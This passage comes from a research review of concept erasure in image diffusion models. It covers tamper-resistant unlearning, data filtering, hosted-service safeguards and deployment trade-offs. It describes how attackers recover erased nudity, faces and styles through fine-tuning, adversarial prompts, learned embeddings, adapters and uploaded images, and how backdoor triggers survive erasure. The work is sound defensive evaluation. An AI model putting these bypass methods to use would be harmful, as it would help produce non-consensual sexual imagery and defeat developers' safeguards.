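$$-L_F(\theta')-\zeta\,\big[L_R(\theta')-L_R(\theta)\big]$$

The first term favors starting weights from which the copy still makes large errors on the concept. The second favors starting weights from which relearning damages the model's other abilities, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of this term. The program then discards the copy and repeats the process with a new sample of pictures. An ordinary erasure method, such as ESD or UCE, does the initial erasing.

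For a small step, the objective is approximately

$$-L_F(\theta)+\tau\,\|\nabla L_F(\theta)\|^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)^{T}\nabla L_R(\theta)$$

Minimising the middle term shrinks the gradient an attacker would follow, so each training step restores less of the erased concept. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that relearning the erased concept degrades related, permitted ones. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction. They designed it because permitted concepts such as skin make nudity easier to relearn.

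They added the objective to six versions of existing erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the resulting models on three sets of pictures. Two sets showed nudity, one generated from a single prompt and the other from several, and the third showed animals and everyday objects. All these pictures, which served as the attacker's data, came from a different image model than the defender's data did. The table gives the percentage of images with nudity, averaged over the six methods.

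| Fine-tuned on | Defence | 0 steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, one prompt | None | 6.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 47.2 |
| Nudity, one prompt | Meta-unlearning | 0.9 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 23.6 | 32.3 |
| Nudity, several prompts | None | 6.6 | 27.3 | 39.7 | 41.7 | 39.6 |
| Nudity, several prompts | Meta-unlearning | 0.9 | 11.0 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| Harmless pictures | None | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
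| Harmless pictures | Meta-unlearning | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Meta-unlearning clearly helps, but against deliberate retraining it mostly just delays the return of nudity. When retrained on the single-prompt pictures, the defended models took 300 steps to reach a nudity rate that undefended ones reached between 50 and 100, and their rate was still rising when the test ended. When the models were retrained on harmless pictures, the defence kept nudity to about a third of the undefended rate throughout.

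The defence reduced ordinary image quality only slightly. For one version of ESD, the Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs rose from 16.0 to 17.0, and for UCE it rose from 17.6 to 19.2.

The defended model did self-destruct at first, as promised. After one step of malicious fine-tuning, its picture for the word "woman" had no human features. The figures improved over the next eleven steps, though their quality stayed fairly low, so an attacker who keeps training may repair some of the damage.

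Gao and colleagues also tested SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased nudity, SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of two living or recent painters, then fine-tuned the models for 100 steps. In the sample pictures, the undefended models produced the erased concepts again and the defended ones did not. Gao and colleagues report no scores for SDXL, so the pictures show that the method can work on a larger model but not how often it does.

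### Resilient unlearning

ResAlign, the defence by Li and colleagues, also looks ahead to later training, and it aims chiefly at ordinary users who might restore nudity by accident. Its objective is

$$-L_F(\theta)+\alpha K(\theta)+\beta\,\big[L_F(\theta)-L_F(\theta_{FT})\big]$$

The first term makes the current model bad at denoising explicit pictures. $K$ measures how far its predictions on harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's. The bracket measures relearning by comparing the error on explicit pictures before fine-tuning with the error at the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{FT}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

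To minimise the last term, the program must know how a change in the starting weights would alter the fine-tuned ones. Computing this exactly means tracing every training step backwards, which takes too much memory. ResAlign instead assumes that fine-tuning ends near its starting point, at the weights $\theta'$ that minimise

$$L_{FT}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

where $L_{FT}$ is the error on the user's pictures and $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may move. Setting the derivative to zero and differentiating again gives

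$$\frac{\partial\theta_{FT}}{\partial\theta}=(I+\gamma H)^{-1}$$

$H$ is the curvature of the user's training error. With $\gamma=1$, a change to the starting weights survives in full where the curvature is zero, but only a tenth of it survives where the curvature is 9. Training on the user's pictures removes most of an edit where those pictures have a strong effect, so ResAlign learns to put its edit where they have little effect.

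A developer can't know which images a user will fine-tune a model on, so ResAlign simulates many short fine-tuning runs with different data, learning rates, optimisers and numbers of steps. Some runs train every weight and others train a LoRA. This variety accounts for most of the reduction in sexual content. On DreamBench++, the rate of sexual content after fine-tuning was 22.7 percent without the look-ahead term and 18.3 percent with it. Varying the simulated data lowered the rate to 3.2 percent, and also varying the training settings lowered it to 1.9 percent.

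The defended model could still learn new subjects. With DreamBooth, it learned a particular dog from five pictures almost as well as the original model did, and only 0.2 percent of its images on the sexual prompts were flagged. With another method, it learned individual people's faces nearly as well as the original. This is useful for making avatars, but it also means that a defence against relearning nudity doesn't stop anyone from teaching the model a real person's face.

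The rate of sexual content rose with the share of explicit training pictures for every method, including ResAlign. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. One added a term to the training objective that pushed the weights away from their starting point. After this attacker trained on explicit pictures, about 24 percent of the models' images contained sexual content, roughly the same as without the added term. That rate is two-thirds of the original model's, so ordinary retraining had already recovered much of the sexual content that ResAlign suppressed.

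A second attacker trained the model on harmless pictures first, then on gradually more explicit ones. This recovered more than training on a single set did, though most of the increase came in the last stage, when the training set included the most explicit pictures.

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for ResAlign's resilience. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small random amount, the expected amount relearned depends on the average curvature of the error on explicit pictures. Minimising the expected relearning should therefore lead to a flat region, where a small move in any direction changes the error little. The assumption of random movement fits a user who fine-tunes on pictures unrelated to the erased concept, but not an attacker, whose training follows the gradient towards the concept.

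Some of ResAlign's strength also comes from the harsh loss it uses for the initial erasure, which can leave distorted, mosaic-like pictures for prompts about the concept or close to it. With ESD's gentler loss instead, the rate was 6.1 percent before fine-tuning on DiffusionDB and 11.8 percent after.

### Later defences

Pan, Gao and colleagues had earlier tried separating harmful from clean pictures in the model's latent space (*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*). When Li and colleagues tested this method, harmful content returned about as much as it did with ESD, and one of the method's two versions severely damaged image quality.

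More recent work has not settled the problem. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a relearning attack, DiMRA, and a defence based on memorisation, DiMUM. It reports that DiMRA reverses leading fine-tuning-based erasure methods and that DiMUM resists it better, but the same team developed both, so DiMUM still needs testing against other people's attacks. *GIFT* (2025) proposes to immunise models against malicious fine-tuning while retaining safe concepts. Casper and colleagues list it among defences that use meta-learning and noise in a model's internal activations.

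*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) shows that a defence's strength can depend heavily on the attacker's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The method aims to maximise the time plain gradient descent takes to relearn a concept. When the attacker used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, relearned versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures much like the original's, and the new defence and older methods were similarly vulnerable on the paper's measure of delay. According to the paper, people seldom train modern models with plain gradient descent.

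Small gradients protect less against Adam than against plain gradient descent, because Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the reduction. Meta-unlearning also relies partly on small gradients, but in a short test Gao and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser made almost no difference. Nudity returned in 26.8 percent of images with plain gradient descent and 25.4 percent with Adam. The effect may depend on how a defence shapes the gradients, so developers have to test the optimisers that people use.

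### What a training budget can hide

A defence can look stronger than it is if the test stops too soon. In the two-weight model, suppose a better defence starts with $a=b=0.01$. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so at first neither moves much. After 20 steps of the same training, the output is only 0.5 percent of its target, and a test that stopped there would make the defence look nearly perfect. But each of these early steps enlarges both weights by nearly a tenth, so the growth compounds. The output reaches 3 percent of its target at step 30, passes 50 percent at step 48 and reaches 93 percent at step 60.

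A higher learning rate, which makes each step larger, would end the slow phase sooner, and so would a start slightly further from zero. The same delay can therefore look long or short depending on the learning rate. Both defences also use approximations that hold only near the starting weights. ResAlign simulates runs of 5 to 30 steps, and its objective relies on fine-tuning staying close to those weights.

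The table sets out what the two best-documented defences faced.

| | Meta-unlearning | ResAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Steps simulated by the defender | 1, 3 or 5 | 5 to 30 |
| Steps in the tests | 50 to 300 | 200 by default, up to 500 |
| Training pictures | Nudity, or everyday objects | Harmless, mixed or explicit |
| Learning rates | 0.00001 | 0.00001 by default; 0.000005 to 0.001 on harmless pictures |
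| Attacker adapted to the defence | No | Yes, in two ways |

Simulating more fine-tuning steps doesn't reliably make a model more resistant. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to five, the rate of nudity after malicious fine-tuning rose from 26.8 to 32.4 percent. ResAlign resisted fine-tuning runs much longer than those it simulated, but its tests across learning rates used harmless pictures, so they don't show how well it resists an attacker who tries several rates on explicit pictures.

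Outside testers usually find weaker resistance than developers do. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defences tested by other researchers withstood only several hundred training steps. Most of this evidence concerns language models. Casper and colleagues add that defenders have trained against narrow classes of attack, and that an attacker can also prune a model, merge it with another or lower its numerical precision. A resistance figure therefore covers only the attacks tested and is at best an upper limit on what a model would withstand from someone free to choose the method.

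### Filtering the training data

If data filtering keeps a model from ever learning a concept, an attacker has nothing to restore and must teach the concept from scratch, which requires the full effort $C_{\text{teach}}$.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained on filtered data, is a public test of how well filtering prevents nudity. In the ESD study, it produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4, a smaller reduction than ESD achieved. Versions 1.4 and 2.0 also differ in other ways, so filtering may not account for the whole reduction.

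These counts measure what the models produce before anyone retrains them, and filtering might do more to slow relearning than to clean up ordinary output. Li and colleagues applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and then fine-tuned it on two sets of harmless pictures. The rate of sexual content rose from 0.4 percent to 3.1 percent with one set and 7.8 percent with the other, no better than with version 1.4. The result gives no sign that filtering made the model more stable, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

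Most of the evidence for filtering comes from language models. Casper and colleagues review studies in which developers removed text about biological hazards before training, and the resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject. Some of these models resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning, but one attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxic language.

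A likely reason is that a field of knowledge consists of many facts and skills that a model can't work out from the rest of its data, so an attacker who wants to restore it must supply them all. A tendency towards rude language is easy to restore because the model already knows the words and grammar.

Nudity seems closer to the second case. A model trained only on clothed people still learns anatomy, skin, poses and lighting, so an attacker has to teach it only what is missing. A painter's style is similar if the training data includes work by imitators. If this comparison holds, the strongest results from language models will not carry over to the concepts that developers most often erase from image models. No study described here has tested the comparison on image models.

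### Limits of filtering

Even small error rates in a filter affect many pictures when the training set is large. Suppose a developer starts with two billion pictures, of which 2 percent are explicit, and uses a filter that catches 99 percent of the explicit ones. About 400,000 explicit pictures remain. If the filter also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the harmless pictures, the developer loses 98 million of them, probably starting with medical illustrations, classical sculpture and photographs of swimmers. A stricter threshold misses fewer explicit pictures but discards more useful ones.

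Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover a filter's failure until a long training run has finished, and may then have to start again. In one language-model study, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training took, but it removed many harmless documents. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

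Even a perfect filter can't prevent a model from combining concepts that remain in its training data. Image models readily draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars without having seen a photograph of one. They may likewise produce an excluded subject by combining permitted concepts, and a developer can't remove all of those concepts without ruining the model for ordinary use.

A user can also supply the information that filtering removed. The language models that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. Image models that accept pictures as well as text have a similar weakness, because a user can provide an example of the missing subject without changing any weights.

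Finally, people can train a filtered model on new data. Pan and colleagues report that malicious fine-tuning can make models produce harmful images despite either erasure or data cleaning. DreamBooth taught a model to depict a specific dog from five pictures, which suggests that teaching a single visual subject can take very few images. Filtering protects best when the missing knowledge is extensive and hard to collect, but knowledge of a face or a style is limited and easy to collect.

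### What developers do before release

Developers can combine filtering with later tuning, but the two need to be described separately because filtering limits what a model learns, while tuning suppresses what it has already learned. The fine-tuning rounds that Black Forest Labs describes for its FLUX models are an example of tuning. According to the survey by Casper and colleagues, the technical report for FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that generates and edits pictures, contains one to three sentences on filtering. That is too little to judge which subjects the company excluded or how many pictures its filters missed.

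The survey covers six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only the reports for FLUX and Wan, a video model from Alibaba, mention filtering for safety. None of the reports mentions training to resist tampering or pre-release tests in which someone retrained the model. Developers may have done safety work they didn't report. For example, NVIDIA's model card lists outside evaluations of FLUX checkpoints, though these used only adversarial prompts.

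A developer who has run only prompt tests can't tell whether users will be able to undo an erasure soon after downloading the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access before the developer publishes the weights. During that period, the developer could fix unexpected failures and let outside testers attempt retraining, while it can still withdraw the model.

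### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and they find it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder attackers. Even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues leave open whether collecting suitable training data would hinder attackers more than the computing does.

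Li and colleagues agree that complete resistance may be impossible, since diffusion models learn new subjects well and an attacker can teach the erased concept as if it were new. But they argue that most people who fine-tune a model don't want to restore nudity, and that those who do will still need more effort if the model resists. Their results support the first point much better than the second. With ResAlign, fine-tuning on harmless pictures brought back between a twentieth and a fifth of the original model's rate of sexual content, while training on explicit pictures brought back about two-thirds.

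Casper and colleagues also think imperfect safeguards are worth building, because several used together can reduce harm more than any one alone. But every model in the tests by Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues started from a public checkpoint, so an attacker could avoid the extra work by using that checkpoint instead.

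## Erasure inside a hosted service

If a company runs an erased model on its own machines and customers reach it only through a web page, most ways of undoing the erasure disappear. The company controls the code, so an adapter or guidance term stays in place for every request. Customers can't retrain the denoiser or compute its gradients. They can still use a different model, but to make this one produce the concept, they have to find an input that the service accepts.

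The operator can also keep improving the safeguard after launch. Li and colleagues report that SPEED, their method for editing weights directly, erases 100 concepts within five seconds. Testing the edited model would take much longer, but the operator could still switch every customer to it soon after a complaint arrives. A patch to a downloaded model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

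Requests to a service also leave a record. Xiong and colleagues' method scores how strongly each prompt expresses an erased concept, then subtracts that concept. They suggest monitoring the scores to detect threats. An operator who logged the scores by account could notice someone asking for the same erased face in forty different wordings, even if every attempt failed.

### The same erasure with and without its weights

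Weng and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They used ESD, UCE and the adapter-based Receler to erase ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an object detector to count how often the erased object appeared. Their white-box attacker learned an embedding for the object on the erased model, while their black-box attacker learned it on the unedited model and inserted it into the erased one.

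The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the erased object. Before erasure, ordinary prompts produced it in 96.1 percent.

| Input | Needs the erased weights | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | No | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial text prompt | No | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | No | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | Yes | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

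Without access to the erased weights, the attacker's success rate with embeddings fell by 44 to 55 percentage points. Against Receler, an embedding from the original model worked slightly worse than typing the object's name. Against ESD and UCE, it beat the name by only about 15 and 17 points, respectively.

A likely reason is that many embeddings make the original model draw an aeroplane, and a search on that model tends to find one close to the word's ordinary meaning, which the erasure has blocked. A search on the erased model has to find an embedding that the edit missed. The gap also depends on how the attacker prepares the embeddings. In a variant of the test without the erased weights, the rate rose to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE, while Receler's barely changed. Keeping the weights private clearly helps, but an attacker without them can exceed the rates of 41.2 and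 35.7 percent.

Only the first two rows apply to a service that accepts only text, because both embedding tests require more access than it gives. ESD did worse against adversarial text than against embeddings learned on the original model, so limiting users to text doesn't make a weak erasure safe.

### What customers can do with text alone

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of its prompt sets came from black-box attacks and another from a white-box attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

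| Method | First black-box set | Second black-box set | White-box set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 60.7 | 58.2 | 86.3 |
| ESD | 47.0 | 54.6 | 76.1 |
| UCE | 71.9 | 22.1 | 79.2 |
| SPM | 26.0 | 35.8 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 10.2 | 13.7 | 64.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 3.4 | 34.6 |
| STEREO | 4.6 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 0.2 | 20.4 |

UCE did worst on the first black-box set but ranked in the middle on the second, so an operator who tried only one set could badly misjudge it. RECE looks far better suited to a hosted service than to a downloadable model. MACE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn stopped more than 95 percent of the attempts in both black-box sets.

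However, a customer can look at each picture and adjust the next request, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't reproduce. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who could request up to 100 pictures for each starting prompt and see every result. The attacker knew which concept the developer had erased but had no access to the weights. Across ESD, UCE, SPM, MACE and Receler, the attack succeeded in 97.8 percent of cases on average, according to a nudity detector not used in the search. An average that high across five methods means the attack succeeded at least 89 percent of the time against each one, so MACE's strong record against fixed prompts did not carry over.

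Generating many pictures makes a high success rate easier to reach, as with IVO, which generates 30 per attempt. If a model showed nudity in 4 percent of its pictures, an attacker would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one such picture in 100 independent tries, but only about an 18 percent chance in five. Limiting repeated attempts can therefore help an operator a lot. Komaei Koma and colleagues switched off the safety filters and did not model rate limits, and they exclude services that allow far fewer requests or withhold pictures. Withholding a picture also removes the feedback that guides the next attempt. A filter that looks for garbled text would help less, because the successful prompts read much more like ordinary language than those of earlier attacks.

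Other erased subjects also reappear. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) describes a test in which language models wrote prompts for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that ESD had edited to erase Mickey Mouse. Each prompt produced a recognisable Mickey more often than a prompt containing his name did. For half of them, the gap reached about 30 percentage points. Receler's erasure of Van Gogh's style was also vulnerable to prompts written this way.

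Erasure may also be weaker from the start if the service runs a newer model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhou and colleagues found that ESD cut nudity detections from 406 to 83 and UCE cut them to 56. On FLUX, ESD cut them only from 460 to 375, and UCE to 162. Both methods were designed for a U-Net, so imperfect adaptation to FLUX may explain part of the difference. Uni-AdaVD, which removes the concept from the text values in the attention layers at run time, left 146 detections on FLUX.

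### Product features that widen access

Many image services accept more than text, and some features give customers part of what an attacker with the weights would have.

A service that accepts custom embeddings lets customers bring one learned on a public model. If the service offers personalisation by learning an embedding on its own erased model from a few photographs a customer uploads, it carries out the white-box search for the customer. Training an erased model against hostile prompts may not stop such a search. *SuMa* (2025) reports that RACE and AdvUnlearn resisted optimised prompts for most kinds of concept but failed against learned embeddings. It attributes the failure to hostile training inputs that don't fully represent the erased concept.

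Uploaded images can also bring back an erased object. Editing software often converts an uploaded picture into a starting latent, and Weng and colleagues tested such latents with an empty prompt. When they computed the latents on the original model, the object appeared in 57.3 percent of pictures from models erased with ESD, 79.0 percent with Receler and 95.2 percent with UCE. When they computed the latents on the erased model, as an editing service would, all three rates were between 92 and 95 percent.

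An uploaded picture may be all a customer needs to produce an erased concept, even though much of the result may come from the picture itself. If an operator erases a politician's name but accepts a photograph of the politician for editing, the photograph supplies the face.

Uploaded adapters change the model's calculations directly. A customer can train a LoRA adapter on a public model of the same design and ask the service to attach it to the erased model. The adapter may restore the concept, however thoroughly the operator erased it. If the service doesn't check adapters, erasure offers little more protection than it would in a downloaded model, although the service's image filter and logs still work.

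In a fine-tuning service, the operator runs the training and can inspect the pictures, limit the number of steps and test the result. Inspection should catch many customers who upload pictures of the erased concept, but it won't prevent the accidental resurgence that Suriyakumar and colleagues found after fine-tuning on other celebrities. An operator could repeat the erasure after each customer's training and test the model again before use. Fast edits such as SPEED would make repeated erasure practical, but none of these studies tested whether it works.

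### What erasure adds to filters

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes prompt classifiers and image checkers as the most common defences in deployed systems. An operator who already has both must decide whether erasure adds enough to justify the damage it does to other pictures. For a hostile request to succeed, the prompt has to pass the first filter, the model has to draw the concept, and the image checker has to miss it:

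$$P=P(\text{passes})\;P(\text{drawn}\,|\,\text{passes})\;P(\text{missed}\,|\,\text{drawn, passes})$$

How much erasure helps a hosted service depends on whether the erasure and the filters fail on different requests. Suppose that 10 percent of hostile prompts pass the first filter, that the unerased model draws the concept for all of them, and that the checker misses 10 percent of the resulting pictures. Without erasure, 1 percent of hostile prompts succeed. If erasure prevents four out of five of those pictures, the rate falls to 0.2 percent. But prompts that get past a text filter tend to avoid the obvious words, and ESD and UCE also handle such prompts badly. If erasure prevents only one picture in five, the rate falls only to 0.8 percent.

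Filters cover some risks better than others. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) compares a keyword list, a text classifier, two image classifiers and a combination of all four. One image classifier detected pornography well but was less effective for other risks. The keyword list outperformed the classifiers, but the benchmark's developers had compiled it for their own prompts, so it would probably do worse on a real service's traffic. Erasure is likely to add the most protection where filters are weak, for instance with a painter's style.

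Erasure also helps customers whose innocent prompts would otherwise produce nudity. An image checker can only withhold the picture, but an erased model may draw a clothed figure that the customer can use.

Neither ESD nor UCE is suited to harms that come from combining harmless subjects. A politician and a prison uniform are both acceptable, but a realistic picture of the politician wearing one may be defamatory. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that erasing single concepts suits such cases poorly and predicts a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness. To catch these harms, a service would need to judge the whole prompt or the finished picture.

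Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 erased to different degrees with DUO, which fine-tunes on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, and added either SLD or SAFREE. SAFREE moves a prompt's embedding away from written descriptions of unwanted content. The table gives the percentage of 95 adversarial prompts for which a detector found no nudity.

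| Strength of erasure | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | SLD with learned embedding | SAFREE with learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Second | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Third | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Weakest | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 93.7 | 94.7 |

SLD added at most 5 points, and SAFREE made two of the four models less safe. Shin and colleagues explain that both methods rely on explicit words such as "nudity", which the erased model was trained to ignore, so SLD has little left to subtract.

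The algebra suggests that ESD could make the problem worse. ESD trains the prediction for "Van Gogh" to differ from the empty prediction by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the painter's original direction. If an operator then adds SLD with the same name and strength $\beta$, the correction becomes

$$-\beta\,(-\eta d)=+\beta\eta d$$

which points towards Van Gogh. Shin and colleagues tested only DUO, so their results don't show how large this effect would be in practice.

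To fix this, they replace the written description with an embedding learned on the erased model from harmful pictures. Pham and colleagues used the same technique to recover erased concepts, but here the embedding specifies what the guidance should avoid. This raised the success rate to at least 93.7 percent in every case (last two columns).

The remedy also changed the pictures more. For the third model with SLD, similarity to the original model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. Learning an embedding took about 15 minutes per model and required a collection of harmful pictures. An embedding learned on a single DUO model also worked on the other three. But it also made the original model produce a harmful picture, so an operator would have to keep it secret.

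For violence, ordinary guidance worked better than the paper's title suggests. On the most weakly erased model, adding SLD raised the success rate from 18.7 to 58.0 percent. But the next stronger DUO model reached 61.3 percent without SLD and changed the pictures by about the same amount, so an operator could have done as well by erasing more strongly.

### Erasing concepts from someone else's model

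An operator may download a third party's model, erase some concepts and host the result behind an interface. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, examined what happens if someone has tampered with the model before the erasure. They planted backdoors, hidden links that make a model produce a chosen concept when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They then applied six erasure methods, as an unsuspecting operator would.

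The most persistent backdoor survived all six erasure methods to some degree. After UCE erased a celebrity, a detector recognised the person in 2.1 percent of pictures requested by name and 82.5 percent of those requested with the trigger. The trigger worked in 57.1 percent of pictures after AdvUnlearn and 19.0 percent after Receler. Receler resisted the backdoor best, but even on a model with no backdoor, it lowered recognition from 91.6 to 67.4 percent for celebrities it should have preserved. For erased objects, the trigger worked in 71.6 percent of pictures on average.

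An attacker may not need to edit the weights directly to restore an erased concept. Braun and colleagues poisoned only the training data and recovered celebrities in 80.2 percent of images after RECE, but in 0.3 percent after AdvUnlearn. In a smaller test on FLUX, they altered the weights. Prompts with the backdoor trigger produced 761 nudity detections after ESD, compared with 275 from an erased model without a backdoor. For UCE, the figures were 702 and 245.

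Keeping the weights private does little against this attack, because the attacker acts before the operator receives the model and then only needs to send it text. The operator's tests may look reassuring because the erased name no longer works. Downloading the model from the original developer reduces the risk of a tampered copy, but not the risk of contaminated training data.

Braun and colleagues found that monitoring the model's internal activations could help detect triggers. Given a random triggered prompt and a random clean one, the monitor would rank the triggered prompt as more suspicious about 90 percent of the time. That is useful for choosing requests to review, but a service with millions of ordinary requests would wrongly block many of them if it relied on this signal alone. An image checker examines the finished picture, so it can work even if the trigger is unknown, but it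 has to recognise the erased subject.

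## What erasure changes for users of downloaded models

A company that hosts an erased model can supplement the erasure with filters, logs and limits on repeated attempts. People who download the model have none of these safeguards unless they install them, so the effect of erasure depends largely on what they want to do.

### The same file for four users

Ordinary users gain the most from erasure. In the ESD study, about 17 percent of the original model's pictures for the I2P prompts showed exposed body parts, compared with 3 percent of the erased model's. If each picture carried the same risk, independent of the others, someone who made 20 pictures from such prompts would have a 98 percent chance of seeing nudity with the original model and a 44 percent chance with the erased one. Everyday prompts carry far less risk. Users can lose the benefit of erasure if they later fine-tune the model,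 because even harmless training sometimes restores an erased concept.

A casual misuser, such as a teenager who wants to see whether the model will draw a nude, has to find wording that gets past the erasure, and some will lose interest. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, point out that many people who make sexual pictures of others without consent are minors with little technical skill. They also describe dozens of applications that let such users make these pictures in minutes. People who use these applications never handle a model file, so erasure affects them only if the application's builders started from the erased model and couldn't restore the erased concept.

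Even when the original model is private, retraining the erased copy may add little to the work a determined misuser already does. Kamachee and colleagues explain that training with DreamBooth expanded the pool of victims from celebrities to anyone with a few pictures online. Someone who can train a model on a stranger's face probably also has the skill and hardware to undo an erasure.

People who modify models for others may pass on a copy that can generate nudity again. Its users may not know that the developer had erased anything, so they can lose the protection even if they don't want nudity.

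### The argument for friction

Friction is the time, skill and money that a safeguard adds to misuse without making it impossible. The argument for friction assumes that most people run a model unchanged. None of the erasure studies measured how many do, but the assumption is plausible because changing a model takes some knowledge and most users have no reason to do it. It supports erasure mainly as a protection against accidents, since someone who wants abusive pictures has a reason to change the model.

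The argument also assumes that added effort makes some would-be abusers give up. Kamachee and colleagues support this with research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. This is encouraging, but a person who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, whereas abusive pictures have no legal version. Removing links also made copies harder to find, while erasure makes a model less useful to an abuser who already has it. The piracy research is therefore better evidence for moderating the places where people find models than for editing the models.

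To conclude that imperfect safeguards reduce harm, one more premise is needed, which is that the people they stop have no equally easy alternative. Let $N$ be the number of people who would like to make abusive pictures, and $F(C)$ the share of them willing to bear an effort $C$. The number who go ahead is

$$M=N\,F(C)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the cheapest route to the pictures.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people who want to generate the erased concept, 900 would spend ten minutes to do so and 300 of them would spend a day. An erasure that takes a day to undo lowers the number who succeed from 900 to 300, provided every other route takes at least as long. If they can get the original model in ten minutes, the number stays at 900.

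Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it as a reason to release future models without safeguards. They argue that safeguards prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, keep abusive tools marginal, and help the law target people who deliberately get around them. They also argue that early releases have lasting effects. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B training set in December 2023, and its publishers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the earlier version.

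This reply is persuasive when the erased model is much better than anything already public. Older models remain available, but their pictures are less convincing, so an abuser who wants the new quality has to restore the erased concept in the new model. The reply does not apply when anyone can download the original version of the erased model.

### When one person restores the concept for everyone

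The most serious objection to the friction argument is that only one person has to overcome the safeguard. Suppose that restoring a concept takes seven minutes of retraining, slightly longer than the short runs described earlier, and that 10,000 people use the result. Each person's share of the work is

$$\frac{7\times 60}{10{,}000}\approx 0.04\text{ seconds}$$

If better erasure made retraining take a thousand times as long, it would take nearly five days, but each person's share would still be only 42 seconds. Kamachee and colleagues cite a defence that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit pictures. Having to train for longer than that might discourage most individuals, but someone more patient could finish the job and publish the result.

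Each user still has to find a restored copy, judge whether it works and is safe to run, and install it. Users can't split this work by sharing copies, so the work becomes the main barrier.

The objection depends on how many people want the erased concept. Many people want a model that draws nudity, so somebody will probably restore one. If only five people wanted to imitate a little-known illustrator, undoing the thousandfold harder erasure would take each of them 23 hours of computing, even if they shared the work equally. Stronger erasure can therefore hinder people who want an obscure concept even when it barely hinders those who want a popular one. The five could still teach a different model the illustrator's style, if that took less time.

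The seven minutes also includes only computing time. The first person to restore a concept has to collect pictures, learn the method and check the result, and some restored copies will produce poor images. But volunteers already do this kind of work for models they want to improve.

### What followed the open release of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers' choices shape how much abuse follows a release. Their main historical evidence is a contrast between two image generators from 2022.

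OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service in April 2022. The company reported filtering sexual pictures out of the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checking finished pictures and suspending suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate pictures of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights, a licence and a safety checker that users could remove. The model's training data included substantial sexual content. Within months, communities had formed to make and share non-consensual sexual images with modified versions.

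The two releases differed in who held the weights, what the models had learned and whether anyone monitored their use, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered. Hosting alone doesn't prevent misuse. Kamachee and colleagues report that in early January 2026, users of Grok, a hosted system, generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

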